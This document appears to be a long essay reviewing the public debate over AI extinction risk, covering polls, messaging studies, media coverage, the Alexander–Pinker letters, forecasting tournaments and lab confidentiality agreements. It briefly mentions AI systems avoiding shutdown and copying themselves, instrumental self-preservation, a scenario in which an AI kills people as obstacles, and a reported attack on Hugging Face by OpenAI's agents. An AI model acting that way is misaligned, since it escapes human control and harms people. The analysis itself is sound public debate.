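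In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for starting with harms that people already recognise. They take the risk of extinction seriously but think most of the public will not act on it, for three psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the research on these tendencies is general and that they have not tested how it applies to AI.

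In a survey on 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also scored well. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

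This is useful evidence about which message wins when people have to choose, but a message that loses every comparison can still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to describe extinction. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, and poor wording could have lowered the average for extinction too. The winning theme also did not clearly lead to action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

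*From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests how these nearer worries could lead to action on the larger one. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and governments could then use the same measures against catastrophic risks. Soares would reply that such rules do not forbid superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that a campaign could get no further than age limits for chatbots. The honesty objection is weaker against them than it looks, because a person can sincerely care about both jobs and extinction and choose which to mention first. It does apply to someone who privately thinks job losses are trivial by comparison but pretends otherwise.

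Two further studies measured how hearing the argument itself affects people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their views most. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts articles about safety and found only a slight increase in concern, too small to distinguish from chance.

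The Harvard result fits Soares's view that people will listen, but the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Newcomers may also move towards the view of whoever speaks to them. Organisers could test this by having a sceptic give the main talk to half of a similar audience. If estimates in that half fell as far as they rose at Harvard, the shifts would be little evidence of the strength of either argument.

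### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Some critics would prefer that people not say "extinction" because they think it distracts from present harms, an argument that Swoboda and colleagues examined. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* replies to it. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes in a passage quoted by *Prospect* that regulation built around "a future fantasy" makes people lose sight of where the real power lies.

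In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

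Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. All participants then rated possible effects of AI by how likely they were or how much they would matter.

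The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This fits poorly with the theory that people shut out reminders of death, although a small change in a rating doesn't mean people will take political action. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A dash means the article reports no result for that measure.

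| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If distraction were strong, most of these numbers would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for running many tests (p = 0.051). It still deserves more attention than the article's title suggests. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall, and its estimate and p-value imply a true effect between a drop of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That makes a large distraction effect unlikely among the people tested. However, chance may not be the only reason the second and third experiments had different results. In the second, each person rated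 one statement from each category, while in the third they rated all of them, and half of the second sample was British.

Across the experiments, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they were thinking of everyone dying. Perhaps the ten-point scale left no room to rate extinction above a very serious present harm, or perhaps participants did not take the existential statements literally.

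The larger limitation is that people can rate any number of dangers as serious, but ministers have limited time and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read one set of headlines. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts this for individuals but leaves open how such discussion affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Stilgoe's complaint is about that process, which the experiments don't test.

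### What surveys of concern can show

Some campaigners claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings of extinction grew louder. They attribute this figure to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. It would matter a great deal to the dispute over candour if it were right.

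Seismic did its fieldwork for that survey in June 2025, so the earlier figure needed to show a change over two years must come from another source. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, used the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion, that concern about loss of control was holding steady at around 60 per cent. Their comparison is also loose, because they cite the five-country survey alongside one that a British government department published in 2023, which sampled a different population. Neither the fall nor the steadiness is established without the same question put to similar samples at both dates.

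A campaigner could report very different levels of public concern from the same survey, depending on which answers they count. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 per cent of 1,509 Americans were concerned in the summer of 2025. That total includes 27 per cent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Counting only "very" and "extremely" gives 58 per cent, and "extremely" alone gives 31.

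Pollsters returned to the subject within days of Coxon's resignation. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. The table shows their results alongside those of the YouGov survey from the previous October.

| Survey of Americans | What people judged | Result |
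|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they are about a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The rising percentages do not show that the September warnings changed opinion, because the polls offered different answers. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could answer "unlikely" to YouGov, "moderate risk" to Public First and "concerned" to Quinnipiac. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) added to the confusion by describing about two-thirds of respondents as warning of "moderate risk", when only 26 per cent chose that answer and more people chose a stronger one. 72news.ru's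 *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 15 per cent saw a very small risk and 7 per cent none.

The same Russian report gives figures from Politico's wider survey of 12,407 people in six countries, including 50.8 per cent in Britain, 48.3 in France and 47.7 in the United States. It presents these as the shares who see such risks, but they probably measure support for a pause in AI development, because the American figure matches the 48 per cent who told Public First that they wanted one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so support for a "pause" may include people who would oppose a permanent ban.

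Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence of a trend. In June 2026, 52 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021 (TechSpot, 2026). In Britain, King's College London found that the share who see more risks than benefits rose from 48 per cent in October 2023 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Both rises came before Coxon's post, and neither question mentions extinction or loss of control. Worries about work probably explain part of the American rise, since 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent two years earlier.

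High concern about AI also does not mean that people consider it the most important problem. When Seismic asked people to rank important problems, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A politician who sees only that 73 per cent are concerned will therefore overestimate how many votes depend on the issue. In YouGov's survey, 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would escape human control, and 85 per cent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, as SmarterArticles notes. These answers are compatible, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction.

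### Whom the news media treat as experts

Most people hear p(doom) estimates from journalists, who choose whom to ask. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect takes up her point, saying that journalists assumed the people making the technology must know best, whether they were promoting it or warning about it, and ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies.

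Her complaint is strongest where a forecast depends on knowledge that AI researchers do not have. Hubinger is very well placed to say whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But whether such a system could kill everyone also depends on biology, energy supply, military security and how governments would respond, and training language models gives nobody special knowledge of these. A reporter could ask the insider what the company has seen, then ask people who study each step about the rest of the argument. Critics would then be answering a specific claim instead of supplying a general note of doubt at the end.

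Some of the coverage was skeptical, though. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or a deliberate use of fear to market Anthropic. Questioning an insider's motives does little to meet Bender's demand, since it doesn't bring in anyone who could test the insider's claims.

Researchers have measured the content of AI news more than its choice of experts. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), paid readers labeled the hopes and fears expressed in paragraphs from news articles. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI was more than three times as large in the study's most recent years as in the 1980s. The study ended years before ChatGPT was released. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a 2024 finding by Sanguinetti and Palomo that news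 outlets often portray AI as an autonomous and opaque entity beyond human control.

An article can use such language while quoting only sceptics, so these results don't confirm Bender's complaint. To test it, researchers could list everyone quoted in the September 2026 coverage, record their employer and field, and note who appears in the opening paragraphs and whose claims the reporter checks. Insiders will naturally dominate a story about an insider's resignation, so coverage of the later policy debate would be a fairer test for bias.

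### Apocalyptic language and violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, reports that the suspect had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. His manifesto listed AI executives to kill. Abrams argues that apocalyptic language makes such attacks more likely because people who believe the end is near accept greater risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. The Islamic State, for example, has used an apocalyptic vision to justify brutality and create urgency.

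Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. The leader came from the rationalist community, the online movement around LessWrong, but Abrams notes that she did not represent it. Abrams's last example is Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who bombed people for nearly 20 years to bring down industrial society. His case weakens the argument as much as it supports it, because he reached his conclusions without any warnings from AI companies.

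Campaigners replied that their movement rejects violence. Liron Shapira, a member of the campaign group PauseAI, said that the suspect had joined its online chat and written about 30 messages. When the man hinted that he might take matters into his own hands, Shapira said, members told him clearly that this was not what they did. Shapira was speaking from memory and has an interest in defending the group. If he is right, hearing people who shared his fear reject violence did not stop the suspect.

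The argument soon moved to a March 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty to halt advanced AI development, whose enforcement could include airstrikes on data centres operating in breach of it. The investor Marc Andreessen treated this as a call for violence, as did Steven Balik, a short seller who debated Shapira after the attack. Balik wanted AI companies to talk more about practical benefits. Shapira answered that any serious treaty needs enforcement and that states, not individuals, would use force.

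Shapira reads the article correctly, since a proposal for governments to enforce a treaty does not permit anyone to attack a person's home. The language could still be dangerous, because a reader could absorb the urgency and ignore the treaty. But a harmful effect on one reader would not make the warning false.

The suspect's own statements are good evidence that fear of extinction was part of his motive, but they can't show that he would have stayed peaceful if AI researchers had spoken more mildly. Belief alone is a very poor predictor of violence. If YouGov's sample was representative, well over 100 million American adults thought in 2025 that AI was likely to destroy humanity, and almost none of them attacked anyone. The few who become violent must differ in some other way, such as isolation, mental illness or contact with people who approve of violence, and there are too few cases to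 tell which.

An experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's could still miss a real but rare effect. If a warning reached 100 million people and moved one in 50 million to violence, it would cause two attacks. Researchers would do better to count monthly threats and attacks against AI companies and compare them with the amount of extinction coverage and with other causes of anger, such as disputes over data centres.

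Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to rely on facts rather than fear. That advice is much harder to follow for a speaker who sincerely believes in a 10 per cent chance of extinction than for one who is exaggerating, because an honest statement of that belief is frightening however calmly it is put. Softening it would create the problem Critch and Krueger described, in which listeners cannot tell a low estimate from a censored one. Speakers can keep the estimate and add, in the same message, which lawful measures they support and that attacking people is wrong. They can also point out that such attacks would not work, since injuring one executive would leave every competing laboratory running.

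## Debates and structured exchanges between opponents

Opponents who face each other have less control over what they discuss than someone who publishes a warning or a rebuttal, and how much less depends on the format. People who disagree about extinction from AI have tried at least four formats. In stage debates, they compete for an audience's approval. Open letters let them answer each other publicly at whatever length they like. Forecasting tournaments reward them for accurate predictions. In adversarial collaborations, they look together for questions whose answers would change their minds.

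### Debates in front of an audience

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience in Toronto to vote on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Over the course of the debate, the share of the audience agreeing with the motion fell from 67 to 64 per cent, and the share disagreeing rose from 33 to 36 per cent. Mitchell and LeCun won because the series awards victory to the side that gains votes.

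A net change of three points may mean that 3 people in 100 changed their minds, or that 13 moved one way and 10 the other. Voters also gave no probabilities, so a listener whose estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 60 per cent to 2 during the evening might have voted the same way twice. The organisers of the Harvard talk did ask for probabilities, and the median rose. The two audiences moved in opposite directions, but they answered different questions after hearing different speakers.

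Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member, hosts a programme called *Doom Debates*. On 6 June 2026 he debated challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley run by LessWrong's team. Shapira (2026) defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that even aligned ones would lead to a deadly outcome. Challengers came up one at a time, and each had to leave once half the audience had raised flags.

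The first challenger argued that training such a system might take more electricity than the world has. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts, which means that far more efficient machines must be possible. The challenger then said he didn't expect superintelligence before 2032, and Shapira answered that 2032 counted as soon. In less than three minutes of questioning, they had found that they hardly disagreed about the date. The flags went up as the challenger began his next sentence.

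The second challenger lasted about two minutes. He suggested that warnings like Shapira's might make researchers more careful, which would make the warnings less likely to come true. Shapira replied that humanity is "generally insane". The challenger's point deserved more time, because a forecast of extinction depends on how people will react to such forecasts. But the audience used the flags only to signal whether they wanted to hear somebody else. Under that rule, an argument that takes ten minutes to explain has little chance, even with an audience that likes arguments.

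A longer debate can examine a disagreement in more depth. In November 2026 Shapira questioned Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker (not the Princeton computer scientist). Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", according to Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He also expected AI to start improving itself within a year, and saw a 5 per cent chance that people would replace every human body with a silicon one by 2050. Shapira's follow-up questions revealed that the dispute was partly about what "doom" means, since many people would count that last outcome as extinction.

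Shapira also asked Narayanan whether anything could change his mind, such as an incident far more shocking than the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Narayanan said he expected much crazier events and still ruled out the death of all humans. He thought that competition, and the need for somebody to pay for every data centre, would stop any one AI from taking over. That argument supports a low probability but can't justify zero, because assigning zero means deciding in advance that no evidence could change the estimate.

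### Alexander and Pinker

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. He was annoyed by posts that Pinker had written or shared on X. Alexander thought Pinker had called people like him paranoid for long enough and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He also wanted to bet money on the result.

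Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complex issue to two options and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends on who buys a ticket. He had taken part in only one, which began with Malcolm Gladwell calling his hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he thought nobody had learned much. He argued that people should bet on checkable predictions, not on how well they persuade an audience.

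In a reply on his blog, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth. He had wanted one so that he could read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. This points to a real weakness of letters, even if it sounds like mere revenge. Most readers won't notice when a writer skips an awkward question, but the silence would be obvious on a stage.

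In the first of his four arguments, Pinker says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He thinks people who predict doom instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing AI. He adds that an intelligent system can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting, which limits what it can know however well it reasons.

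Alexander answered that he needs only an everyday comparison. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually but saw no argument that this would happen just below the human level. To show that abilities rise together, he cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in which one general factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on any benchmark, and studies that found a similar factor in rats and primates. He also recalled a 2017 joke paper which "proved" that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

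This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing. But test scores would rise together even if the skills had little else in common, because training a larger model on more data improves it at nearly everything at once. The evidence also doesn't address Pinker's point about experiments. A system that surpassed every biologist at reasoning might still need months of laboratory work to find out whether a new pathogen spreads. Alexander could reply that it would need fewer experiments than people do, or could run many at once, but how much time that would save depends on biology and can't be determined from benchmark scores.

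The letters were more productive when they turned to Pinker's past predictions, because Alexander could quote them. In 2022 both men had discussed in writing, with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whether larger models would overcome the failures of GPT-3. Marcus had noticed, for example, that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander predicted that scaling would fix such errors and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 later got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that progress would be exponential.

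Pinker had already conceded some points before Alexander replied. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his first letter, he admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. Given the timing, he probably changed his mind because of the models themselves, and the letter gave him an occasion to say so. He did not become more worried about extinction. He takes seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and wants to address them through safety engineering with independent oversight.

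Pinker also argues that stories like the paper-clip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume an AI that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. Readers had objected to the first claim years earlier. In a comment on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an admirer of Pinker's books was sad that he had discussed AI for years without mentioning instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal leads to subgoals such as survival. On that view, an AI can be dangerous without a lust for power. One example is the "AI 2027" ending quoted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), in which the AI kills people because they are an "impediment" to its factories and solar panels.

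The second half is harder to dismiss. Engineers would not knowingly build a system with one goal and no concern for people. The paper-clip story fails if training can reliably give a system that concern, but it still holds in some form if training only makes the system look concerned. So the dispute depends on whether alignment is likely to work. Experiments on existing models provide some evidence about that, but arguing over whether machines want to dominate does not.

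In the first part of his second letter, published on 23 November under the heading "Really? Really?", Pinker writes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, higher than the betting odds that Marco Rubio will win the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison is amusing, but showing that Alexander's estimate is high doesn't show that it is wrong. Pinker adds that "AI 2027" named 2027 as the most likely year, which was then six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. The forecast for 2027 was about when AI would surpass people, and a reader of Pinker's opening could easily think that Alexander had expected to be dead by now.

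Pinker's older objection is more useful. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he complained that people in this debate build long chains of reasoning from one dubious assumption after another. Such chains do weaken quickly. If an argument has five steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. This is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom, but not to call the conclusion preposterous. Alexander's lower figure is also close to 17 per cent.

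The same passage helps explain why the exchange was so personal. Pinker wrote in 2026 that he had attacked ideas and never Alexander himself. In 2023, however, he had said that people who worry about extinction share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Alexander belongs to the rationalist community and could reasonably take this as a remark about people like him. He went further in return, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Both men argued about who had insulted whom in space they could have used to discuss alignment.

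*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody that awards points for the open letters in the novelist's voice, concludes that both men think AI is dangerous and want to regulate but not ban it, and that they differ only over what kind of thing it is. That is mostly right, but they favor quite different kinds of regulation. Alexander wants international agreements to slow AI down, while Pinker relies on careful engineering and oversight. Length was also becoming a problem, because open letters reward thoroughness and nobody has to stop. *Quillette*, which published both of Pinker's letters, lists the first as an 8-minute read and the second as a 52-minute one.

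### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was meant to rely on financial incentives rather than eloquence. Participants included 80 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear war or other dangers, and 89 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then mixed the two groups in the same teams, and finally the teams read one another's reasoning.

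The institute could reward accuracy on questions that would have answers within a few years, but not on extinction by 2100, because nobody would be alive to receive a prize if it happened. For such questions, it rewarded people for predicting what other participants would estimate. It also gave prizes for persuasive explanations. To predict an opponent's estimate, people have to learn how the opponent thinks, which a stage debate does not require. The drawback is that they can do this well without believing the opponent's reasoning.

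After months of discussion the groups remained far apart. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. The institute considered several reasons. Participants had dozens of questions to answer and may have spent too little time on this one. The money may have been too little to make anyone study an opposing case closely. The groups also distrusted each other, as superforecasters could suspect that only worried people choose to study extinction, while experts could suspect that generalists had never looked at the subject properly.

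These forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT, and some of the shorter-term ones made alongside them can now be checked. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute checked all the questions that had come due, neither group was clearly more accurate overall, and people who had forecast well in the short run were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The mathematics result therefore weakens the superforecasters' claim to be better judges of AI, but it does not show that the experts' 3 per cent was right.

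### The adversarial collaboration

The institute's next project, in the spring of 2023, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. They discussed one subject, rather than the dozens in the earlier project, and typically spent dozens of hours on it. They looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about 2100. Participants gained nothing by scoring points off their opponents, and they had to say in advance what would count against their own views.

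| Median estimate | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament: extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| 2023 collaboration, at the start: existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| 2023 collaboration: severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The worried group lowered its estimate by five points, and the sceptics barely changed theirs. The institute concluded that the groups understood each other, had put in the work, and expected broadly similar things in the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen after that and about which side had to prove its case. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, that people adapt, and that an extraordinary claim such as a prediction of extinction needs strong evidence. Worried participants thought that creating something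 more capable than humans was dangerous unless shown otherwise.

The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, which uses a wider definition of harm that includes a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. Over a thousand years, the groups were only ten points apart on this measure. People who had looked irreconcilable on extinction by 2100 largely agreed that AI could eventually go very badly, which an audience vote for or against a motion would not have shown.

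One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

Suppose worried people give the evaluators' discovery a 50 per cent chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent if it happened and 15 per cent if it didn't. They now put the risk at 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20 per cent. Sceptics give the discovery a 30 per cent chance and would put the risk well below 1 per cent either way. If the true chance of the discovery is halfway between, at 40 per cent, the worried group will on average end up at 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19 per cent, and the gap will shrink by about a point. If both groups had agreed on the chance of the discovery, the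 gap would not shrink on average, because each group's estimate would already allow for both possible results. A crux is therefore useful only if the two sides predict different things, and these two groups made much the same predictions for the period up to 2030.

This result suggests that a few more years of evidence may not settle the argument. But it comes from 22 people whom the institute chose partly because they disagreed strongly. Most of the sceptics were generalist forecasters and most of the others were specialists, so the apparent difference in their views about AI could reflect their professions instead.

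### Whether there are two camps at all

All four formats tend to sort people into two sides. Another familiar division puts "safety" researchers, who worry about extinction, against "ethics" researchers, who worry about bias, surveillance and other present harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described this as a new conflict over identity, exposed by the argument about the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas expanded the case in *Views on AI aren't binary*, calling the division a caricature.

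Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that ethics and safety researchers disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI is. Ethics researchers usually think it is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, while safety researchers expect it to become possible eventually. They trace many of the other quarrels to this disagreement, including those over money and over whether the other side is acting in good faith. The two groups also differ in their values, since work on extinction tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while work on present harms gives priority to those who are already worst off. But both groups distrust technology companies, blame competition and weak accountability for much of the danger, and support many of the same rules.

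The harm comes from bundling these questions together. If everyone who fears extinction also has to doubt that bias matters, each side loses what political scientists call surprising validators, people whose support for a claim carries weight because they seem to belong to the other side. Gary Marcus, who like Pinker fits neither side's stereotype, could be one. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026), he rejects extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy, but insists that AI is already doing harm, that many of its risks are real, and that Jacob Coxon was a credible witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

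Surveys of researchers mostly support Bristow and colleagues. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, 86 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Even at the lower figure, at least 24 per cent of researchers must be in both groups, because 86 and 38 add up to 124, whereas two separate camps would have almost no overlap.

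The next round, in 2024, covered 1,580 researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and that 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He guesses that the figures would be higher now. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about its future, which could inflate both percentages but is unlikely to account for the whole overlap.

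*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 study that gave experts articles about safety, did find two clusters among the 111 experts it surveyed. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that they may not be able to control. Bristow and colleagues put this same disagreement at the root of the others, so on this one question there may well be two camps. But 78 per cent of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people in the "tool" cluster must have agreed too.

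The study also found that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, and that the least worried knew least about such ideas. Some sceptics may therefore be rejecting an argument they have never heard. It is just as possible that people who find the subject silly don't read about it, in which case teaching them the term would not change their views.

### What changed anyone's mind

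The adversarial collaboration showed most clearly where a disagreement came from. It could separate how likely people thought a disaster was from when they expected it and what they would count as one. The letters between Alexander and Pinker did this only in part, because they included a clear test of old predictions but a much less clear argument about intelligence. Live questioning found disagreements over words faster than either. None of these formats brought committed opponents close to agreement about extinction. Four days after his second letter, Pinker was still asking on a podcast where the estimates come from, according to *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

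People do sometimes report changing their minds. The political writer Richard Hanania says in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that an email discussion with Pinker and his own interview of the economist Robin Hanson, another sceptic, shifted his views "quite a bit". He was already exploring the question, knew both men and had no audience to impress, which probably made it easier, but he was hearing mainly from one side. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Shapira says that a live debate in 2023 with the alignment researcher Quintin Pope forced him to update his position. He does not say by how much, and in June 2026 he was still telling audiences that AI would probably kill everyone.

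The measured changes in opinion are no more reliable. The Munk vote comes from one evening, the collaboration had 22 participants, and neither had a comparison group that took no part. The worried group's estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, which could reflect the sceptics' arguments or just eight weeks of thinking about one number. Researchers could test this by recruiting several hundred people with known estimates and randomly assigning them to watch a debate, read an exchange of letters, search for cruxes with an opponent, or do nothing. They would need to ask everyone the same question again six months later, because the effect of a good line in a debate may not last that long.

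## How employment, money and company interests shape who speaks

Alexander and Pinker could check each other's claims because they argued from published evidence. But the people who know most about unreleased AI systems work for the companies that build them, and they can lose their jobs, their savings or even their right to stay in the country if they speak openly. Money affects outsiders too, since someone has to fund safety research, political campaigns and some of the journalism.

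### What a contract can stop an employee from saying

A confidentiality clause forbids employees to reveal non-public information. Companies have a good reason to want one, because a competitor could copy a model more easily if it knew details of how the model was trained. But such clauses usually cover far more than trade secrets. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, notes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that confidential information also includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give a company no competitive advantage. An employee who knows that a safety test went badly may have to keep quiet about it, even if competitors would learn nothing useful.

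A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism itself, including criticism that is true and reveals no secrets.

Many AI employees receive part of their pay as equity, a stake in the company. It vests in stages, so they must stay for an agreed time before each part becomes theirs. Someone who resigns in protest loses whatever hasn't vested, even if the contract allows criticism. Vested equity can discourage criticism too, because its value falls if a warning frightens investors.

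Speaking publicly is even riskier for some people because of their immigration status. A foreign engineer in the United States on an H-1B, a common work visa, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer to sponsor them, change status or leave. Besides losing a salary, a dismissed visa holder may have to move a family to another country.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. According to the passage Willison (2024) reproduces, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this threat "egregious and unusual".

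Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote "AI 2027", refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

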